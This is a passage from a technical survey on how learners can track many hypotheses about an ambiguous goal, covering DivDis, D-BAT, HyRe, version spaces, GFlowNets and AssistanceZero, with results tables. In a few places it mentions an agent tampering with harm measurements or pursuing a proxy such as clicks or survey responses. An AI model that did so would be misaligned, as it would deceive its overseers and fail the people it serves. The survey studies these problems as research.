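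| Labelling of the new images | Agreement score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement score, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 50.0% | 0.55 | 50.0% |
| True | 0.83 | 100.0% | 0.84 | 100.0% |
| Found by D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| Found by DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The methods found structured hypotheses, unlike most of the q^N possible labellings, which are arbitrary, but these hypotheses were still mostly wrong. On Waterbirds they had higher agreement scores than the true labels, so ranking by score would have put the intended hypothesis below them. Other network designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Starting from a pretrained network greatly improved accuracy on Waterbirds but barely changed the agreement scores, so a high score did not distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones. Benoit and colleagues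 also draw on work by Atanov and colleagues (2022), who searched for labellings with high agreement scores and found many that differ from one another and from the human categories.

The intended hypothesis is often not the simplest. To test this, Shah and colleagues designed the images that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle, and their results held for other pairs of classes. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it, and by this measure the digit is much simpler than the vehicle. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* argues that the problem gets worse as tasks get harder, because a more complex task leaves room for more spurious patterns that are simpler than the intended one. This is consistent with the description lengths. If the intended hypothesis takes L bits, there can be almost 2^L shorter descriptions, and that limit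 doubles with each extra bit. A list that starts with the simplest hypothesis might have to go through all of the shorter ones that fit the data before it reaches the intended one.

Simplicity also depends on the learner. Benoit and colleagues constructed two labellings of the same images and found that two kinds of network each favoured a different one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applied a spectral analysis, which breaks down what a network has learned into ranked components, to the digits and vehicles. When it treated the top-ranked components as the most important features, it found networks that do respond to the vehicle. Ranking features differently can therefore find a hypothesis that ordinary training misses, but someone still has to know which ranking to use.

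Armstrong's families also multiply when there is more than one split. The rewards defined over people could depend on whether they smile or on whether they report being happy, and could include or exclude cheerful robots. With s independent two-way splits, there are 2^s families, or 1,024 for ten splits. This is far fewer than 10^307, but still too many to train one at a time. A preference for simplicity removes most of the contrived hypotheses, but it doesn't make the list short or ensure that the intended hypothesis is near the top.

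### Training more heads

A learner could train more hypotheses and use the disambiguate stage to pick the right one, which would take few additional labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula for random labels, two heads need 35 labels, 100 heads need about 66, and a million need about 140, if the gap in error rate stays the same. The difficulty is in training a set of heads that includes the intended hypothesis.

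DivDis can cover the set in a toy problem where the training points fill two opposite quadrants of a plane, one for each class. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads, each limited to a straight boundary, and found that together they spanned the whole range of straight boundaries that fit. These boundaries all pass through the centre, so they differ only in angle, over a range of 90 degrees. Twenty evenly spaced heads would leave gaps of less than five degrees. But with n features, the same spacing would take roughly 20^(n−1) heads, which is 512 billion for ten features.

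However, covering every hypothesis may not be necessary. In a version with three features, Lee and colleagues trained two, three or five heads. Each head moved towards relying on a single feature, while independently trained networks all used a similar mixture of the three. If heads reliably end up relying on single features, about n heads would be enough for n features.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* introduced a harder test in which each image is a collage of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, every block predicts the label. To find out which blocks a network had learned to use, the researchers tested it on collages where only one block predicted the label and the other three were random. They trained 32 ordinary networks and repeated the experiment five times. Every network used only the digit and did no better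 than chance when a different block predicted the label. When the 32 networks were trained with the paper's penalty on similar gradients, each of the four blocks was used by at least one network.

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the same collages. For each set, the table shows the best accuracy any member achieved on each block, where chance is 50%. The top row comes from networks trained on collages where only that block predicted the label, so it shows roughly the best accuracy this kind of network can achieve.

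| Set of hypotheses | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient method, 8 separate networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient method, 16 separate networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient method, 32 networks with a shared backbone | 99.6% | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.2% |

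Going from two heads to four improved DivDis's results on every block. But even with four heads for four features, it did not fully recover the harder ones. It achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over chance on house numbers and clothing, but only 18% on the photograph.

Still, DivDis did much better than its objective guarantees. By the earlier count, 16,384 functions of the four blocks fit the training data. Four of these functions, one for each choice of three blocks, output "yes" if an odd number of the three show their "yes" image. They get every training label right because the blocks always agree in training. On DivDis's unlabelled data, where the blocks vary independently, the four rules' predictions are independent of one another, so they satisfy the objective perfectly. Yet each rule would score 50% on all four tests. The four rules are an example of the kind of set that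 Proposition 2 describes. Here the network's bias helped DivDis avoid them, because single blocks are easier for a network to learn than odd-or-even rules.

The gradient method's results were less consistent. Going from 8 to 16 networks improved its accuracy on the photograph but cut its accuracy on house numbers by ten percentage points. In Lee and colleagues' reimplementation, the same change raised accuracy on house numbers from 70.0% to 86.3%. On larger images, the method found only the digit even with 16 networks, while DivDis's results changed little. With up to 96 networks, the gradient method outperformed DivDis on the original collages, so more hypotheses can help, though each added network increases the computation required.

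### When more hypotheses stop helping

The collages have four features by design, but on more realistic images Benoit and colleagues found almost no benefit from training more than two hypotheses. For each method and dataset, they took the second-best pretrained network they had tried and tested whether more hypotheses would close the gap with the best one. They assumed that the disambiguate stage always picks the best hypothesis. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds with complete correlation and ordinary accuracy for Office-Home.

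| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The largest gain, 2.3 points for DivDis on Waterbirds, is well within the variation between runs. By comparison, switching to the best pretrained network gained 10 to 21 points with only two hypotheses.

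D-BAT's figures never fall because it trains its networks one after another and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But on Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth networks scored about 45% each, below the second network's 57.1%.

D-BAT's penalty has a problem when there are more than two hypotheses but only two labels. If the first two networks confidently give an example different labels, a third has to agree with one of them. Its penalty is then −log p for one and −log(1 − p) for the other, where p is the probability it gives to one of the labels. The sum is lowest at p = ½, so the penalty pushes the third network towards giving both labels equal probability on the examples where the first two disagree. This may help explain the weaker results on Waterbirds, which has two classes. Office-Home has 65, and the later networks there did about as well as the second.

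DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding heads can make the earlier ones worse. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number to 64 on Waterbirds, the accuracy of the best head dropped. They suspect that training fails to minimise the diversity term with more than about eight heads, because the term averages over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so separating two identical heads barely lowers the loss. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. The drop in accuracy may reflect this particular loss rather than a general limit. They did not test D-BAT with 64 hypotheses because it would have taken too much compute.

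*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* reduces the computation by comparing only one random pair of members in each batch and training only the last two layers of each network. This made it possible to train an ensemble of 50 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, a single model scored 37.9%. Averaging the predictions of 5 diversified members gave 43.0%, and averaging 50 gave 50.6%. An ordinary ensemble scored 39.9% with 5 members and 38.8% with 50. DivDis and D-BAT, with 5 members each, scored 36.3% and 37.8%, no better than the single model.

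Larger sets can help, but this result concerns averaging. An average can be more accurate than its members because their errors cancel out, even if none of them has learned the intended hypothesis. The method can also produce members that don't fit the data and so don't count as hypotheses. In the ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images, the five members typically gave five different answers even on ordinary images, so at least four of them were wrong.

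### A hundred heads on a reward model

HyRe, the method that reweights 100 heads on a reward model, uses fixed random networks to keep the heads different, so it doesn't need to compare pairs of them. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that explicit penalties for similarity could overwhelm the training labels and produce diverse but inaccurate heads. The 100 heads have only about 550,000 parameters, so memory is hardly a constraint.

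One to five examples per category can be enough for a small gain. On RewardBench, a larger version with 8 billion parameters matched the original model at 94.0% before seeing any examples, and reached 94.3% with one example per category and 94.7% with five. Even after 20 examples, HyRe spread its weights over the equivalent of about 43 heads on average instead of committing to one. The weights were more concentrated in tests where the heads disagreed more.

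Lee and colleagues also tested how much the number of heads matters by taking random subsets of the 100 trained heads. The table gives average accuracy on ten parts of RewardBench.

| Heads | No examples, equal weights | 20 examples, reweighted | Gain from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.9% | 90.9% | 1.0 points |
| 25 | 92.2% | 93.0% | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 1.3 points |

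Most of the benefit of more heads appears before HyRe uses any examples, so it comes from averaging. Using 20 times as many heads increased the gain from reweighting by only about 0.3 points, which suggests that the extra heads mostly repeat differences that a smaller set already contains.

HyRe works best when people have different preferences, partly because the training data contain examples of them. A reward model learns from comparisons made by many people, some of whom might prefer short answers and others thorough ones, so different heads can lean towards different preferences. Lee and colleagues illustrated this by training heads on the pooled labels of simulated labellers, who each divided points in a square along a different line. The average of the heads matched the consensus, while individual heads drew sharp boundaries of their own. The more diverse the heads were, the more closely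 the best of them matched a labeller whose data they had not seen. A few examples from a new person can then show which heads best match that person.

*Covariate shift*, where the inputs themselves change, is a different problem. Wildlife cameras in a new location might show unfamiliar backgrounds and lighting. If the training data contains no disagreement about how to handle them, nothing in it makes the heads differ in the way that matters. HyRe's output is a weighted average of the heads' outputs, so if every head gives the same wrong answer, reweighting them cannot correct it.

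That is consistent with the results on the four datasets where reweighting made no difference:

| Dataset | Measure | Equal weights | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (online comments) | Worst-group accuracy | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.8% | 32.8% |
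| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | F1 score, which combines missed and false detections | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Reweighting can still help with some changes in the inputs. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, HyRe raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, although results varied by several points between runs. It also did better than fine-tuning when both used four or eight labelled images from the new hospital. Fine-tuning did better with more images because it can create new hypotheses.

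## Can a very large set of hypotheses be tracked without listing it?

DivDis, D-BAT and HyRe store each hypothesis as its own head or network, so the memory and compute they need rise with the number of hypotheses. But a learner can also describe a set without listing its members. For example, "even numbers below a billion" describes about 500 million numbers. Each way of doing this works only if the set has a certain kind of regularity.

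### Storing the parts instead of the combinations

Suppose a household robot's goal depends on 20 concepts, such as "tidy" and "safe", and its training data leave three possible readings of each. A hypothesis about the whole goal consists of one reading per concept, so there are 3^20 hypotheses, or about 3.5 billion. If the concepts are independent, meaning that learning what "tidy" means gives no information about what "safe" means, the robot only needs to store a probability for each of the 60 readings. It can get the probability of any hypothesis by multiplying the probabilities of the 20 readings in it.

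This works as long as each piece of evidence concerns a single concept. Suppose "tidy" means either "out of sight" or "in the usual place", and "safe" means either "out of children's reach" or "locked away". All four combinations are equally likely. The robot puts the kitchen knives in a high, unlocked cupboard where they don't normally go, and the owner objects. The objection rules out only the combination of "out of sight" and "out of children's reach", and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each. "Out of sight" and "out of children's reach" now each have a probability of one third. A robot that stores only these separate probabilities and multiplies them gives the excluded combination a probability of one ninth instead of zero.

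The robot could instead store a joint table for each pair of concepts. With three readings per concept, each table has nine entries, so all 190 pairs need only 1,710. But an owner's judgment of a whole day's work could depend on all 20 concepts, and an exact record of what it implies might need all 3.5 billion entries. Evidence that connects "tidy" to "safe" and "safe" to "quiet" also connects "tidy" to "quiet". Fast exact methods exist when the connections form a chain or a tree, but when they are dense, the computation can grow exponentially.

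An exception is a reward that is a sum of separate contributions, one per concept. The expected reward then depends only on the separate probabilities, even when the concepts are linked. For example, a robot that earns one point for tidiness and one for safety can plan with 60 numbers, provided they are accurate. If it earned a point only when both conditions held, it would also need to know how they are linked.

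### Storing the edges of the set

A *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit every example so far. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes a classic way to store one, which Tom Mitchell published in 1982. The learner orders hypotheses from specific to general and stores only the most specific and most general ones that fit. Every hypothesis between these two boundaries also fits.

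For example, if ten features always occur together in training, 1,023 rules that each require one or more of them fit the data. The most specific rule requires all ten features, and the ten most general rules require one each, so these 11 rules represent all 1,023. If a person then accepts an example that lacks one feature, the learner drops that feature from both boundaries, and ten rules represent the remaining 511.

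The boundaries can also grow. Suppose there are 20 features in ten pairs, and a person rejects ten examples, each lacking both features of a different pair but having all the others. Any rule that fits must require at least one feature from every pair. The general boundary then includes all 2^10, or 1,024, rules that require exactly one feature from each pair.

Even when the boundaries are small, finding the right hypothesis can take many labels. If a hypothesis can be any function of the ten features, two boundary functions describe the whole set. One accepts only the combination with every feature, and the other rejects only the combination with none. But the learner would still need labels for the other 1,022 combinations to find the right hypothesis. A single wrong label would also permanently remove the true hypothesis from the version space.

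Program synthesis, in which software writes a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, uses a different kind of compression. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes *version space algebras*, which can store up to 10^50 programs. Their leaves list short program fragments, a union node combines alternatives, and a join node stands for every way of combining fragments with a given operation. If a program joins three pieces of text and there are 1,000 ways to produce each piece, one join node and 3,000 leaf entries represent a billion programs. Koppel (2021) proved in *Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata* that these structures are a special case of tree automata, an older formalism that saves space by sharing parts in the same way.

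A join node is a form of factoring, so it needs parts that can vary independently. Each new example adds constraints, so the learner has to intersect the old structure with a new one. In the worst case the result is as large as the product of their sizes, so a long series of examples can undo the compression. The set can also stay large through many examples. In one case from *SynGuar* (2021), up to 10^42 programs remained after the first input and output, and the method needed 149 examples to guarantee, with high probability, a program close to the target.

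These methods depend on a known language for writing hypotheses. Neural network weights have no comparable grammar, although simple heads on a fixed backbone are an exception. DivDis used 20 heads to cover a set of straight boundaries that could have been described by its two extreme angles. No description this short is known for a deep network whose features also change during training.

### How many questions would it take?

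Even if every yes/no answer halves the set, identifying one of 3^20 hypotheses takes at least 32 answers in the worst case. Asking about one concept at a time comes close, because two questions are enough to choose among three readings. Twenty concepts then take at most 40 questions, and about 33 on average if the readings are equally likely. But if the learner can only ask "Is this complete description exactly what you meant?", each "no" removes one hypothesis, and the learner could need almost 3.5 billion answers.

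*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) measured how many questions a learner needs in practice. The hypotheses are formulas about sequences of events, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between". The learner constructs a sequence on which its current guess and a rival formula disagree, such as two pickups followed by one delivery. A teacher labels the sequence as acceptable or not, and the learner rules out every formula that disagrees with the label.

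The table shows averages for tests in which the learner could ask about any sequence. The questions include ten random sequences that the teacher labelled at the start.

| Size of the true formula | Formulas generated | Questions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 55,800 | 15.7 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 18.6 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 3,944,000 | 20.9 | 7.94 |

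The number of formulas grew about 20,000-fold, while the number of questions only doubled. Repeatedly halving 3.9 million candidates would leave one after about 22 answers. The learner could need slightly fewer because many formulas mean the same thing. In theory, an unlucky learner could eliminate just one distinct hypothesis per question, but this learner did far better than that.

Computation was the tighter limit because this learner lists its hypotheses. Allowing formulas two steps larger than a target of size 7 produced 31.4 million candidates in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Roy and Huang also tried an implicit version that stores only the constraints a formula must satisfy and uses a solver to find formulas that meet them. It used less memory, about 0.6 gigabytes, but the search was slow, and only two of eight runs finished within ten minutes. When formulas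 could be one step larger still, none finished. In all 16 runs, the learner already had a correct formula and was spending its time ruling out other ways of writing it.

In simulated environments, the learner found the right formula every time when it compared its guess with all the rivals, but in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs when it compared its guess with three rivals per round, depending on how it ordered them. Testing on 60 random runs of the environment exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and testing on 300 exposed 21. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most 0.2% of random runs. A learner has to search deliberately to find such rare disagreements.

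Correct hints from the teacher about the type of rule reduced the number of questions by up to 16% when the learner used them to restrict its search. Incorrect hints used the same way cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%, because the learner sometimes settled on a formula that fitted both the labels and the bad hint. When the learner used hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, incorrect ones did no lasting damage. The teacher was a program that never mislabelled a sequence, so real users would probably be harder to learn from.

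Some hypotheses can't be separated by any available question. In a simulated taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" give the same answer on every possible sequence, because delivery requires a pickup. The difference is harmless there. But if the rules changed so that passengers could board by themselves, the two hypotheses would give different answers on some sequences, and no question asked before the change could have shown which was correct.

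People also provide information through their actions. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act together to maximise a shared reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. Adding a block at the side is the only good next move for shape A, while shape B allows a block at the side or on top. If the person adds one at the side, a robot that assumes people simply pursue their goal raises its probability for A from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.2 rises to at most one third, so the robot goes on to build B.

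A robot can do better if it expects people to choose informative actions. It infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so a block at the side indicates A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning can identify the goal in one step and solve the whole game exactly if each goal has a distinguishing action. But a single choice among 20 actions can distinguish at most 20 goals.

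### Dropping the improbable hypotheses

A learner can also limit the set by keeping only hypotheses with a probability of at least *a*. There are at most 1/*a* of these, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With a threshold of 1%, the learner keeps at most 100 hypotheses, however many it started with.

The true hypothesis might not be among those kept. Under a simplicity weighting, a hypothesis that takes 40 bits to state starts with a probability near 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. A threshold low enough to keep it could admit up to 1.1 trillion hypotheses. Evidence can raise the true hypothesis's probability, and 34 answers that each doubled it would take it above 1%. But ambiguous training data do not provide such evidence, because two hypotheses that predict the data equally well keep their initial relative probability. If "maximise clicks" takes 10 bits and the intended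 goal takes 40, "maximise clicks" remains about a billion times more probable than the intended goal until the agent meets a case where the two differ.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove what it takes to keep the truth in the set. They rank theories of the world by probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for all theories ranked at or above it. The true theory then always stays in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

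α < δ · P(true theory),

where P is the probability before any data. For a 40-bit theory and a 1% chance of failure, α must be below about 9 × 10^−15. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies the same rule to models of a human demonstrator and recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's weight. The programmers have to estimate that weight, since they don't know which model is true.

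The experiment by Bengio and colleagues had only 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. Keeping the chance of failure to 1% would require an α below about one in 100,000, which would exclude no theories at the start. Bengio and colleagues also warn that approximating the set of theories above the threshold is much harder than approximating the probabilities themselves.

One of their examples resembles measurement tampering. The theories "harm occurs" and "harm is recorded" make the same predictions as long as the recording system works, so data alone won't favour either one. If the threshold α is small enough, both stay in the set, and the agent can treat tampering as a possible harm before it has seen any. A threshold set too high would discard whichever theory started out less probable.

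Another option is to keep enough hypotheses to cover a chosen share of the total probability. The algorithm in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) adds models, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds that share. A learner that is already fairly certain needs only a few models. But if 3.5 billion hypotheses are equally likely, covering 99% of the probability means keeping almost all of them.

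Thresholds work better when combined with factoring. Suppose the 40 bits come from 20 independent concepts, and the right reading of each concept takes 2 bits. Each right reading then starts with a probability of one quarter, so a 1% threshold applied to each concept separately keeps it. The same threshold applied to complete hypotheses would delete the correct combination.

### Sampling and learned inference

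Particle methods represent a huge set by a sample of, say, 1,000 weighted hypotheses. When new evidence arrives, the learner increases the weight of hypotheses that predicted it, copies the heaviest, drops the lightest, and often makes small random changes to the copies. The sample doesn't have to grow with the set, but it has to contain something close to the truth. A thousand random draws have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including a particular 40-bit hypothesis. Small changes can lead to it only if the intermediate hypotheses also fit the evidence fairly well. HyRe resembles a particle method that never makes these small changes.

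A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, learns to produce good samples directly. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. The network builds an object in steps. For the household robot it might choose a reading of "tidy", then one of "safe", and so on through all 20 concepts. Training aims to make the probability of producing a hypothesis x proportional to a score R(x), which here would be its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicts the data. A common training rule requires that, for every sequence of steps leading to x,

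Z · ∏ P_F = R(x) · ∏ P_B.

P_F is the probability of each forward step, P_B is the probability of each step when the network takes the hypothesis apart, and Z is a learned estimate of the total score of all hypotheses. If each hypothesis can be built in only one order, every P_B is 1 and the network produces x with probability R(x)/Z. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones, so the network can represent links between concepts that 60 separate probabilities could not represent.

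One application of GFlowNets is learning which variables directly affect which others, a task close to learning the beliefs Q in an agent's world model. Even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 causal graphs. According to the survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026), GFlowNets often explore the plausible graphs much faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard family of methods, which moves between candidate graphs by random steps.

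The guarantee holds only if the training rule is satisfied for every sequence, but the network trains only on sequences it tries. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) proves that the amount of training needed depends on how well those attempts cover the sequences that ought to be probable. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, point out that the training loss can look converged while the network misses whole regions of high-scoring objects. This is a serious failure for ambiguity tracking, because the learner would appear to have ruled out an alternative that it had overlooked.

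Their remedy is to train many networks and a classifier that assigns each network its own region. On a genetic design task with 1,024 best solutions, 64 networks trained this way found 39% of them, compared with 31% for 64 independent networks and 20% for 64 copies that shared their updates. Younis and colleagues also tested grids with up to 16^10 (2^40) positions, using at most 262 million attempts, or about one for every 4,200 positions in the largest grid. More networks generally helped when the rewards formed patterns, but not when a few tiny rewarded regions lay far apart. An intended hypothesis would be just as hard to find if no similar hypotheses were partly successful.

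The network must also be able to represent the right probabilities. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) gives a small example in which common graph networks cannot distinguish two possible next steps. A GFlowNet built on such a network gives both outcomes the same probability, whatever their scores. Adding a memory of earlier steps fixes the problem in this example.

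Learned inference is usually tied to one kind of model and needs retraining for another, which is a further problem for an agent that keeps adding features to its world model. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network that works across different priors, types of data and numbers of unknowns. However, the network approximates beliefs by a Gaussian, which has only one peak, so if two readings were far apart, it would blur them together or lose one.

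The most ambitious plan for learned inference is Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the system's world model should output probabilities over explanatory theories, and suggests GFlowNets as one way to do the inference. The version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) never has to write out a complete theory of the world. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, either in one pass through a network or by averaging over a small set of explanations that another learned component proposes.

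That makes the computation more plausible, but it still relies on the network's estimates and on the proposed explanations including the important ones. The 2026 paper is a theoretical argument that specifies what the step turning raw text into statements must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its safety bound is also relative to the ideal probabilities given the data, which could be wrong if the data omit a hazard.

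### AssistanceZero: 10^400 possible goals

The strongest evidence that an agent can act under a very large number of hypotheses comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game in which a person builds a house and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. The game has over 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20. The two players share a reward of +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

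The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards. With PPO, the assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, it learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points. The reward was also noisy because it partly depended on what the person did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks helped a little.

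AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AssistanceZero's network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs: a policy for the assistant's next action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house. To plan, the program simulates an action by the assistant, samples the person's response from the network's prediction, and updates its beliefs about the house. It scores each step by the reward expected under those beliefs, and repeats this along many possible sequences of actions.

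The table shows results from 1,000 games on unseen houses with a simulated person, a network trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the person's work by about a fifth, and more of the house got built. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the tree search after training, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during play. The assistant did need memory to accumulate evidence about the plan. In a smaller test, removing the network's recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to slightly below zero.

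The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight simulated humans. Assistants trained with simulated humans that built almost perfectly did worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best approach to simulating people combined imitation with planning. When the assistant used that model, the simulated person needed 179 actions, compared with 245 when working alone and 241 when helped by an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

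Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

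### What made this possible?

AssistanceZero never lists its 10^400 goals. It represents its beliefs about the house as ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. This factoring works even though the blocks in a house are far from independent. Each action earns or loses a point according to the plan for a single cell, so the expected reward depends only on that cell's probabilities. The network accounts for the links between cells when it recalculates all 11,000 numbers from the history after every action. A block removed from one part of a wall can therefore change its predictions for the rest of the wall.

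That requires knowing the format of goals in advance. The designers knew that every goal was a grid of blocks and that the total reward was the sum of the rewards for each cell. The household robot has no such grid, and its reward might depend on whether an outcome is tidy, safe and welcome all at once.

AssistanceZero also had a training distribution of houses that people had built, and after each training game the network could learn from the true plan. Most of the 10^400 possible grids are random jumbles of blocks that would never appear. If all the grids had been equally likely, the assistant would have needed to see more than 90 human actions to identify the goal, even if every action were perfectly informative, because each is a choice among roughly 20,000. Since people build walls, floors and roofs, the assistant could see the outline of a foundation and start digging. The test houses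 came from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone wants an unfamiliar kind of structure.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. The goals would be a large collection of written task descriptions, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, a goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass. Programming seems the most promising next step because tests have a clear format and provide many training examples.

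Written descriptions also provide a training distribution, but the original ambiguity can remain in them. In Minecraft, the meaning of a stone block in a particular cell is clear, and the assistant only has to learn whether the person wants one there. If the description is "make the customer happy", the judge has to decide whether smiles or survey clicks count, and the assistant will learn the judge's interpretation. An open-ended world model also changes the format for goals as it grows. When the survey agent adds a feature for smiles, goals can refer to something that its earlier set of hypotheses could not represent, and no dataset of past goals gives the right answer for cases that nobody has yet had to decide.

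## Do diversity objectives find meaningful alternatives or trivial ones?

In Minecraft, every goal AssistanceZero could represent was a grid of blocks, so its alternatives were at least the right kind of thing. Diversity objectives have no such format. They score hypotheses by how their answers relate to each other on the unlabelled target data, and two hypotheses can score very well without giving people a real choice.

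### Trivial ways to differ

Suppose one head has learned to classify cows and camels by the background. Another head can disagree with it on every new photograph by giving the opposite answers, "camel" for grass and "cow" for sand. Lee and colleagues call this second head the "adversary" of the first. It adds nothing, because it still classifies by the background. It must also classify the training photographs correctly, but a flexible network could do this by detecting a feature found only in the new photographs, such as a different kind of image compression, and inverting its answers only when that feature is present.

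An inverted head can even be mistaken for the intended one. If all the new photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, the head gets every animal right by inverting the background cue, and labels for those photographs would seem to confirm that it recognises animals. It would fail only later, on a photograph of a cow on grass with the same mark.

DivDis rewards statistical independence between heads instead of disagreement. This avoids rewarding a head that inverts another's answers, because the inverted answers are fully determined by the originals and so are not independent of them.

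Its optional term on the mix of labels discourages the other trivial solution, which is to label every new photograph "cow". But a head can satisfy that term by labeling the expected number of photographs "cow", regardless of which ones it picks.

Heads can also be independent while using arbitrary patterns, including ones that people can't see. Suppose the new photographs contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, and that half of each combination came from camera A and half from camera B, which has slightly different sensor noise. One head classifies by animal for camera A and by background for camera B, and another head does the reverse. Both fit the training data. On the new photographs, they agree when animal and background match, which is half the time, and disagree otherwise. Their answers are independent, so they score as well as a pair that separates "animal"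 from "background", even though each head is right on only 75% of the photographs.

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE partly to avoid such mixtures. It trains heads to be confident where they disagree, which pushes the boundaries between classes into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts also have their boundaries in such regions, since few photographs show something halfway between a cow and a camel. This assumption draws on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the conjecture that many different learners converge on similar concepts. DivDis does not train heads to be confident, and Daniels and colleagues found that it was relatively poor at recovering both concepts on realistic datasets. But training for confidence does not rule out trivial distinctions, because images from two cameras can also form distinct clusters with nothing in between.

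### How the unlabelled data change the answer

Benoit and colleagues constructed an example simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are points in a square, and a hypothesis is a straight line through the centre with a different label on each side. The true rule assigns class 1 to the right half of the square, and the spurious rule assigns it to the bottom half. All the training data come from the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. They disagree everywhere in the other two quarters.

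The example assumes the learner finds the spurious rule first and then trains a second hypothesis to differ from it. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so Benoit and colleagues built a sequential version to compare with D-BAT. Their Proposition 1 gives the second hypothesis for different spurious ratios in the unlabelled data.

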